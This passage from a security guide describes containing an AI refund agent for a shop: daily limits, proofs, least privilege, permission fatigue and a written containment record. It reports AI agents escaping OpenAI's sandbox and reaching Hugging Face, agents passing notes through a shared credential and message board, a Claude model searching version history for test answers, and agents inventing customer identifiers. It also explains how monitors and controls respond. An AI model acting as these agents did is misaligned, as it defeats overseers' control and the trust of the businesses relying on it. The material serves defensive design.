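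A classifier doesn't get tired, but it can be fooled. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the classifier still missed 7%. Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Fewer approvals for better evidence

Asking for approval less often when the evidence is strong saves people's attention. Metere's scheme gives every agent skill one of four levels: UNVERIFIED, DECLARED, TESTED or FORMAL. The runtime treats each skill as UNVERIFIED until there is evidence for a higher level, and a person must approve every irreversible action by an UNVERIFIED skill. Approval requests become less frequent from DECLARED upwards. FORMAL requires a machine-checkable proof that the skill stays within its declared capabilities.

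The scheme has the right incentive, since a supplier who wants fewer interruptions must provide evidence. But DECLARED ranks below TESTED, so the number of approvals required can start to fall before anyone has run a test. The levels also measure only how confident the shop can be that a skill stays within its declared capabilities, not how dangerous those capabilities are. Metere allows a skill to declare more capabilities than it uses, because operators can spot the excess by comparing the two lists. A skill that declared both refunds and payouts to any bank account could therefore reach the top level.

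The shop should base its approval requirements on the worst action its limits allow, and use the evidence to decide whether to trust those limits. A proved limit of €2,000 a day could reasonably remove the need to approve each refund. A proof that the agent only pays refunds would not be enough, because it doesn't limit the total.

### Does a proof justify a larger limit?

Suppose the engineers had at first only tested the engine's daily limit, and then completed the proof. A manager suggests raising the limit from €2,000 to €50,000 because the engine is now so reliable. All the probabilities below are invented.

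Each year there is a 10% chance that the model side fails, through an attack or a serious mistake, and somebody notices within a day. The loss is then one day's limit, L. There is also a chance p that the engine itself fails and pays out on all 2,000 eligible orders, at a cost of €200,000. The expected yearly loss is

0.10 × L + p × 200,000.

With tests alone, p is 2%. With the proof it is 0.1%, not zero, because the proof's assumptions could be false.

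| Engine | Daily limit | Loss from the model side | Loss from the engine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | €2,000 | €200 | €4,000 | €4,200 |
| Proved | €2,000 | €200 | €200 | €400 |
| Proved | €40,000 | €4,000 | €200 | €4,200 |
| Proved | €50,000 | €5,000 | €200 | €5,200 |

The proof saves €3,800 a year if the limit doesn't change. Raising the limit to €40,000 cancels the saving, and raising it to €50,000 leaves the shop worse off with a proved engine than it was with a tested one.

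The manager first assumes that a proof makes the engine less likely to fail. This is true if the proof covers the daily limit as well as the older limit of €100 per order.

The limit is low mainly because an attacker might gain control of the model, not because the engine might fail. If an attacker did gain control, a proved engine would work correctly and still pay out as much as the limit allows.

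The last premise, that the saving outweighs the extra exposure, depends on the numbers. If the shop took five days to notice an attack, the gain would disappear at a limit of €9,600. If the model side failed in only 1% of years, even a limit of €200,000 would leave the shop better off than before the proof. The answer therefore depends on how often the model side fails, the figure the shop knows least about. A larger limit may also make failures more frequent by making the shop a more attractive target.

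Minimizing expected loss alone would always lead to a limit of zero, so the manager can fairly reply that larger grants bring benefits. Anthropic makes this argument about its own staff, writing that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access is now routine and its developers are more productive. As agents become more capable, not using them also means giving up more benefits.

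For the shop, the benefit of a higher limit depends on how often refund requests exceed the current one. Refunds normally come to a few hundred euros a day, so on most days a higher limit changes nothing. But suppose a kettle turns out to be faulty and 300 customers ask for €100 refunds on the same day. The engine pays the first 20 and sends the other 280 to staff, which costs the shop about €700 at five minutes per refund and €30 an hour. A permanent limit of €30,000 would avoid this cost but add 0.10 × €28,000 = €2,800 to the expected yearly loss, so it would pay for itself only if there were at least four such days a year.

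Raising the limit to €30,000 for a single day is much cheaper, with an expected loss of about €8 (€2,800 ÷ 365). A member of staff would have to confirm the fault with the warehouse, because a sudden flood of complaints could be an attack, and then make the change somewhere the model can't reach.

### Bernstein's objection

All of this relies on least privilege, which *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (Bernstein, 2007) calls "fundamentally wrong". Bernstein wrote qmail, a mail server that more than a million machines were running by then. In the paper, he also raised a standing reward, unclaimed after ten years, for the first security hole found in qmail.

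Bernstein objects that taking privileges away from a program may reduce the damage from a security hole but almost never closes the hole. His example is a helper program in the Netscape browser that looked up internet addresses. Researchers had confined it so that it couldn't read the user's disk, but an attacker who took it over could still falsify every address it returned and steal the user's web connections, so the bug needed fixing as much as it had before the confinement.

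Bernstein recommends reducing bugs, reducing code and, above all, reducing trusted code. He calls code untrusted if it can't violate the user's security requirements however badly it behaves. For example, a mail server needs code to extract an address from a message. If that code can read only the message and output only one string, an attacker who takes it over can choose the string, but the attacker could already do that by writing the message.

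One answer is that the amount of damage matters even when the bug remains. *Qmail retrospective* (2025), a commentary on the paper, compares an attacker who crashes an online shop's site with one who steals its customers' names, addresses and card details. The shop has to fix the bug either way, but would much prefer the crash.

In 2005, the researcher Georgi Guninski reported three flaws in qmail. According to Help Net Security's *Vulnerability in Qmail mail transport agent allows RCE* (2020), Bernstein replied that nobody could exploit them in a default installation, because the process that received mail had a strict memory limit, and the flaws were not fixed. Fifteen years later, the security company Qualys found that they also affected another qmail process, which had no memory limit by default, and built a working attack. Qmail was a small program written carefully by an expert, but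 it still depended on an assumption that was true of only one of these processes. The attack could run commands as almost any user of the machine, but not as the administrator. That restriction was worth having, though Bernstein could fairly point out that it left everyone's mail exposed.

The objection is weakest for language models, because it depends on someone being able to fix the bug. Engineers could correct Netscape's helper, but nobody knows how to make a model immune to prompt injection, so limiting the damage is the main option left.

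Bernstein's positive advice still fits the shop well. The refund engine and the gateway are small pieces of trusted code that enforce the daily limit on refunds and the privacy of other customers' records, so the model is untrusted code for those two requirements. The model is still trusted for a third, that only genuine complaints lead to refunds. The Netscape example also shows why each email needs its own session. The helper was dangerous because it handled data from many sources and each could affect the others. An agent that answers every customer in one long conversation has the same problem.

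### What restriction costs

Restrictions can make an agent slower and less useful. CaMeL's policies, for example, cut its completed tasks almost in half. Dantas and colleagues' finding about blocked actions comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes airline bookings or shop orders while following written rules, such as confirming the customer's identity first. The researchers ran 2,970 conversations with two small models, of 9 and 20 billion parameters. Some agents acted directly, while others had a planner and a verifier that could reject an action and let the agent revise it. The same model played every role.

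The verifier's 94% catch rate comes from one setting, the larger model's shop conversations. No design in any setting completed more than 5.3% of tasks both correctly and without a violation. Agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, an increase called the "verifier tax".

Agents without a verifier did no better than those with one. They completed between 0% and 2.6% of tasks safely, and their overall success rates were about the same. With a verifier, conversations succeeded 21.3% of the time when there were no rejections or errors, 18.7% when the verifier's rejections were the only setback, and 7.7% when there was both a rejection and a technical error, such as an invalid tool call. In these tests the verifier mainly added computation, and the models performed poorly with or without it.

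The most common violation was an invented identifier, which appeared in 93.7% of the larger model's retail conversations. In one case the customer declined to give personal details, so the agent looked up an account under a made-up name, and the simulated shop accepted it. A verifier that reads text can't easily trace where a name came from. Sah and colleagues propose a fixed check that every identifier appeared earlier in the session's records, but they haven't tested it. Their definition of a violation may also be stricter than a shop needs, because taken literally it covers any identifier that didn't come from the system's own data, including an order number the customer typed.

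The models were far smaller than those that companies now use as agents. For the shop, the study supports using simple mediators more than it supports avoiding mediators. The gateway takes the customer's identity from the incoming email's address, so the model cannot fabricate one, and comparing two customer numbers uses no tokens.

A less obvious problem with overly narrow permissions is that people remove the restrictions. Claude Code lets users write rules that allow certain commands without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written at least one by hand. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed a whole programming language, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Each permission request may have been sensible, but together they led many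 people to grant far more access than slightly wider defaults would have.

The shop could make the same mistake with its gateway. Some customers order from one email address and write from another, and the gateway sends all of them to staff. If that happens forty times a day, somebody will eventually suggest restoring the agent's ability to search all 50,000 records. A better fix is to let customers confirm a second address through a link sent to the first. This removes most of the extra work and keeps the limit of one customer per session.

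## Recording the containment choice and keeping it accurate

The shop's limits are now set in several places, including the refund engine's code, the gateway and the payment provider's settings. An engineer who joins next year will find the €2,000 limit in the code but no reason for it, and won't know whether raising it to €20,000 would be safe. The shop therefore needs a containment record, a written statement of what the agent may reach, the assumptions behind that choice, and who accepted the remaining risk.

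### Limits that somebody chose

Every agent has some limit on the damage it can do, whether or not anybody set one. While the harness could read the payment token, the limit on the shop's losses was the account's balance, €1,500,000. The shop chose the €2,000 limit because refunds normally come to a few hundred euros a day and the business could bear a €2,000 loss.

Reviewing a limit means checking whether the reasons for it still hold. If normal refunds grew to €1,800 a day, one reason for the €2,000 limit would be gone, so the shop would know to reconsider it. The €1,500,000 limit had no reasons to check. Someone who discovered it could decide whether to accept it, but they would be choosing it for the first time. A chosen limit can still be a bad one, but a reviewer can check it against the reasons for choosing it.

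OpenAI's package service involved both kinds. OpenAI writes that its network controls balanced security and usefulness based on its "understanding of the threat at the time". A reviewer could have asked whether that understanding was still correct as models improved. But nobody decided that agents in separate sandboxes should be able to leave notes for one another through a shared credential.

Defaults also build up from small decisions. In AWS's guidance on agents, *Agent identity and permission management* warns about teams that widen an agent's permissions each time it hits an access error, without asking whether the agent should have that access. The agent ends up with a set of permissions that nobody chose as a whole.

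### What the record holds

A useful record has seven entries:

1. The effects the agent may cause, each with its limit.
2. The effects ruled out, each with the mechanism that prevents it. An instruction in the prompt isn't a mechanism.
3. Each assumption, with its evidence and an owner who must speak up if it stops being true.
4. The largest loss the business accepts.
5. How somebody would notice a breach, and who may stop the agent.
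6. Who accepted the remaining risk. This should be someone who answers for the loss, not the engineer who built the system.
7. The date or event that ends the record's validity.

The shop's record fits on about a page. It begins with the effects.

| Effect | Limit, or what is at stake | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed: refunds | €100 per order and €2,000 in any 24 hours, to the original payment method | Refund engine |
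| Allowed: reading orders | Only those of the customer whose stored address matches the email | Gateway |
| Allowed: sending email | Plain text to that address, with links only to the shop's site | Gateway |
| Ruled out: payouts to bank accounts | Up to €1,500,000 | The engine has no payout function, and the harness can't read the token |
| Ruled out: reading other customers' records | 49,999 records | Gateway |
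| Ruled out: forwarding incoming mail | All future mail | The gateway has no such function and keeps the email credential |
| Ruled out: other connections from the harness | Any data the harness holds | Network rules outside the harness's virtual machine |

The assumptions come next.

| Assumption | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| The engine's clock, storage and order records are correct, as its proof requires | Test | Engine's developer |
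| Every payment goes through the engine | Test: the provider's list of payments matches the engine's | Bookkeeper |
| The gateway identifies the right customer | Test on sample emails | Gateway's developer |
| The harness starts a new session for each email | Test | Harness's developer |
| The harness holds no administrator's credential for the cloud account | Audit of its settings | Infrastructure engineer |
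| The virtual machines stay separate | Cloud provider's declaration | Infrastructure engineer |

The last part covers losses and responsibility.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Largest accepted loss | €8,000 in refunds, and the order details of any customer whose mailbox an attacker controls |
| Accepted without a limit | Untrue statements to customers |
| Noticing a breach | An alert to the engineer on call when refunds in 24 hours pass €1,000; the bookkeeper checks every refund each Monday |
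| Stopping the agent | The engineer on call may cancel the payment token and stop the harness without asking anyone; only the owner may restart them |
| Accepted by | The shop's owner, 1 December 2026 |
| Lapses | 1 March 2027, or earlier after any change that reopens the choice |

An attacker who sets off the alert can take at most €2,000 if the engineer responds within 24 hours. An attacker could also avoid the alert by taking just under €1,000 a day until the Monday check. The €8,000 worst case is six days of this followed by a burst on the seventh (6 × €1,000 + €2,000). The engineer's 24 hours must include weekends. If nobody read alerts between Friday evening and Monday morning, a burst could use the daily limit three times and cost €6,000.

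The €1,500,000 figure is valid only while its assumptions are true. One assumption is that the virtual machines are separated, and the only evidence for this is a supplier's declaration. An owner who sees this in the record before signing could reasonably refuse to sign until the engineers replace the engine's payment token with one limited to refunds.

### How an accurate record becomes false

A record can become false even if nobody at the shop changes the agent. Anthropic points out that a team can read the code of a tool installed on its own machines and pin its version, but the operator of a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time after the team approves it. Suppose the payment provider starts letting customers redirect a refund to a new card. The engine's proof is still valid, but the entry "to the original payment method" is now wrong.

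Credentials tend to grow. If the gateway fails to find a returned order, an engineer in a hurry may give its credential access to more of the database than it needs. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends a permission boundary, a fixed ceiling that applies even if someone later edits the agent's own permissions. If P is the set of permissions that people have granted and B is the boundary, the agent can use only

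P ∩ B ⊆ B.

A hurried change to P can't take the agent outside B, although it can still use up any slack inside it.

Some systems check a permission once, when the agent starts, and then reuse the answer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, describes an invented case similar to the shop's. A company's agent sorts support tickets and looks up accounts. The company adds another supplier's scheduling component without a full review and grants it broad access at startup. When an attacker takes over that component, the agent keeps relying on the old permission decisions, and the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

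Updates that are harmless on their own can together make the containment record inaccurate. OpenAI writes that security gaps often come from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks. At the shop, one developer might make the gateway log full customer records to help find a fault, and another might later let the harness read the logs. The harness could then read customer records that the gateway would have blocked it from reading directly.

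A new model can also make entries in the record wrong. Anthropic has found that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at getting round unwritten restrictions. One Claude model, for example, searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to join the improvised message board when they had more computation to spend on a task, and that 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from the 22% that no model had ever solved. Longer runs and harder tasks can therefore matter as much as a new model. Limits enforced by a mediator still hold, but entries that people only assume to be true, such as "the harness has no other route to the internet", may turn out to be false.

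### Changes that reopen the choice

The shop should reopen its record after any change that could add an effect, break an assumption or raise the accepted loss.

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new tool, or a new function in an existing one | The graph of effective reach, and combinations of capabilities |
| A wider credential | Every effect ruled out |
| A new version of the engine, the gateway, the harness or the software beneath them | The proof, test or audit of that component |
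| A new model, longer runs or harder tasks | Assumptions that no program enforces |
| A change at the email, payment or cloud provider | The entries that rely on that provider |
| More customers, a larger balance or more normal refunds | The accepted loss and the alert level |

Rewording the prompt isn't on the list because no prompt can change what the engine and the gateway allow, so the containment choice stands. The shop should still test whether its agent answers customers well after a rewording, since a post on the AWS security blog includes prompt changes among those that can introduce new failures.

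A temporary change needs an end date. If the shop raises its refund limit to €30,000 for one day because of a faulty kettle, the engineers should set the limit to reset automatically when the day ends, and the owner should sign to accept the larger possible loss.

### Testing the record

The "ruled out" entries already describe the tests. The shop replaces the model with a short script that sends the requests a hijacked model might send. The script requests a payout, another customer's order and an email to an outside address, then tries to open an internet connection from the harness. Each attempt should fail and leave a log entry. Ziv Karliner, chief executive of the security company Pillar Security, says in a commentary for SC Media that companies in general should confirm their controls actually stop attempted violations, because a policy an agent is supposed to follow may not stop anything.

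The ways of detecting and stopping a breach also need testing. The engineers can push a test copy of the engine past €1,000 and see whether the alert reaches someone. They can also cancel a spare token and time how long the provider keeps accepting it. OpenAI's guide for security managers advises checking that a suspension also ends credentials issued before it and work already delegated.

The shop's tests should target the proof's assumptions. Sending thousands of refund requests to the proved engine would teach the shop little, since the proof already covers them. For example, the engineers can move the clock back an hour, restart the engine halfway through a payment, and compare the provider's list of payments with the engine's. A payment that appears only on the provider's list took another route, so the assumption that every payment goes through the engine is false. The comparison takes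 minutes, and the bookkeeper can repeat it every Monday.

A failed attempt to escape containment doesn't show that later attempts will fail, though a single success proves the record wrong. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before agents escaped from it. After its staff rebuilt the package service, agents tried three times on 6 July to reach outside addresses through it, and the service blocked each attempt. About 35 hours later, an agent got through. Tests therefore need to be repeated, and a record that relies on them needs an expiry date.

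### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI's technical report describes a new security design for its research systems. The design assumes that an attacker or a model may take over any one workload, service or machine, and aims to keep that from giving access to the others.

OpenAI first denied all outgoing connections from its research sandboxes and removed the package service from them. It now approves a small set of destinations. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another service, though some may use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. The ban on indirect access addresses the path that a list of direct connections had missed. Firewalls outside the workloads enforce these limits, and further controls aim to stop a workload from altering its own boundary.

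High-risk code must run in virtual machines. Network controls apply at the sandbox and, independently, at the group of servers around it. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still reach.

OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to regularly attack its research systems and check that the boundaries hold. In August, its existing security teams were still running the first assessments, and continuous automated testing was still a goal.

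OpenAI is adding sensors, decoys that raise an alarm when touched, and programs that repeatedly test whether controls work. It also requires monitors to read the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is developing a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

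In June, on-call staff let a suspicious test continue, but under the 30-minute rule, doubt is now enough reason to pause. OpenAI is also specifying who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, which corresponds to the "stopping the agent" entry in the shop's record.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but during the investigation OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise these behaviours, so the estimate is a poor guide to how the monitors would handle unfamiliar ones. The report also describes many of the measures as work in progress.

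An automatic stop would help the shop less than it helps OpenAI, because a hijacked model could request 20 refunds of €100 in seconds. Pausing refunds after an unanswered alert would protect the shop from further losses over a weekend, but it would not prevent the loss of the first €2,000.

### What official and industry guidance asks for in writing

Several guidance documents from 2025 and 2026 together cover most of the entries in the shop's record. They recommend practices but don't legally require them.

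| Source | What to write down | How to keep it current |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Legal accountability and risk ownership; explicit "do-not-do" rules; approved tools and versions; who delegated what to whom | Compare the register of agents with those actually running; give delegations an expiry |
| AWS | For each tool, its approved version, permissions, data classification, and review and expiry dates; permitted paths between groups of agents | Detect differences automatically; review permissions every quarter |
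| OpenAI's guide | The paths that data and authority take; credible ways to abuse them; controls and accountable owners | Name the events that trigger a new review |

The AWS entries come from several pages of its guidance, including *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments*, which lists the fields for each tool, and *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents*, which covers the permitted paths. AWS recommends its own paid products for most of the steps, but an organisation could keep the same fields in a plain file. For the software inside an agent, OpenAI's guide points to a bill of materials, which is a list of components. OWASP, a security organisation, helps developers generate this kind of list.

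The agencies go furthest on which tasks to allow, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive work. Read strictly, this would exclude the shop's agent, which handles personal data and money. The shop could argue that the work is low-risk because refunds are limited to €2,000 and the agent can access only one customer at a time. This argument is stronger for refunds, where the limit is proved, than for customer data, where the shop has only tested its gateway and can't undo a leak.

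OpenAI's guide comes closest to recommending that companies put a figure on the loss they accept, because it describes the worst effect an agent can complete before another independent decision. The fields AWS lists describe tools, so a company could fill in every one and still not know that two approved tools together expose 50,000 records.

NIST has not yet published detailed controls for agents. Its project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated in October 2026, lists planned sets of controls for single agents and for groups of agents, but the only draft outline posted there covers predictive AI. The page has a new title because a September executive order tells US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

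### When a record turns into paperwork

Companies may fill in such a record once, sign it and forget it. AWS considers it a common failure for a company to keep its list of approved tools as a static document while agents call tools that aren't on it. Software that looks like a control may not restrict access either. When a company adds a tool to AWS's gateway for agents, every agent that can reach the gateway can use the tool immediately, unless a separate policy denies access by default.

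The remedy is to have a program compare the record with the running system. Let C be the effects that the current settings permit and R the effects that the record allows. The program looks for anything in

C \ R,

the effects that the system permits and nobody accepted. Each night it can read the payment token's permissions, the engine's limit, the network rules and the version of each component. If it finds a difference, it alerts the engineer on call and the engine sends refunds to staff until somebody resolves it. Neither the model nor the harness should be able to change the record, the program or the logs. The shop should also require a second person to approve edits, because a mistaken edit to R would hide a real difference.

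AWS describes lists of approved tools that developers' programs typically fetch every 24 hours, so a tool that a company withdraws in the morning might stay in use until the next day. For something as serious as a leaked payment token, the shop should cancel the token itself rather than wait for a list to update.

The program can't check whether the order records are true or whether the cloud provider keeps its virtual machines apart. It also can't check the owner's acceptance of a loss, because that isn't a setting. For these entries the shop relies on repeated tests and an end date. After 1 March, the engine should send every refund to staff until the owner renews the record. Refunds total only a few hundred euros on a normal day, so this would take staff little time, but enough for somebody to notice.

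The owner may also get into the habit of signing renewals without reading them, as many people do with permission requests. Karliner suggests requiring evidence from realistic tests before deploying an agent and before giving it more capabilities. The shop can require the same for renewals by having the engine accept a new end date only with that month's test results.
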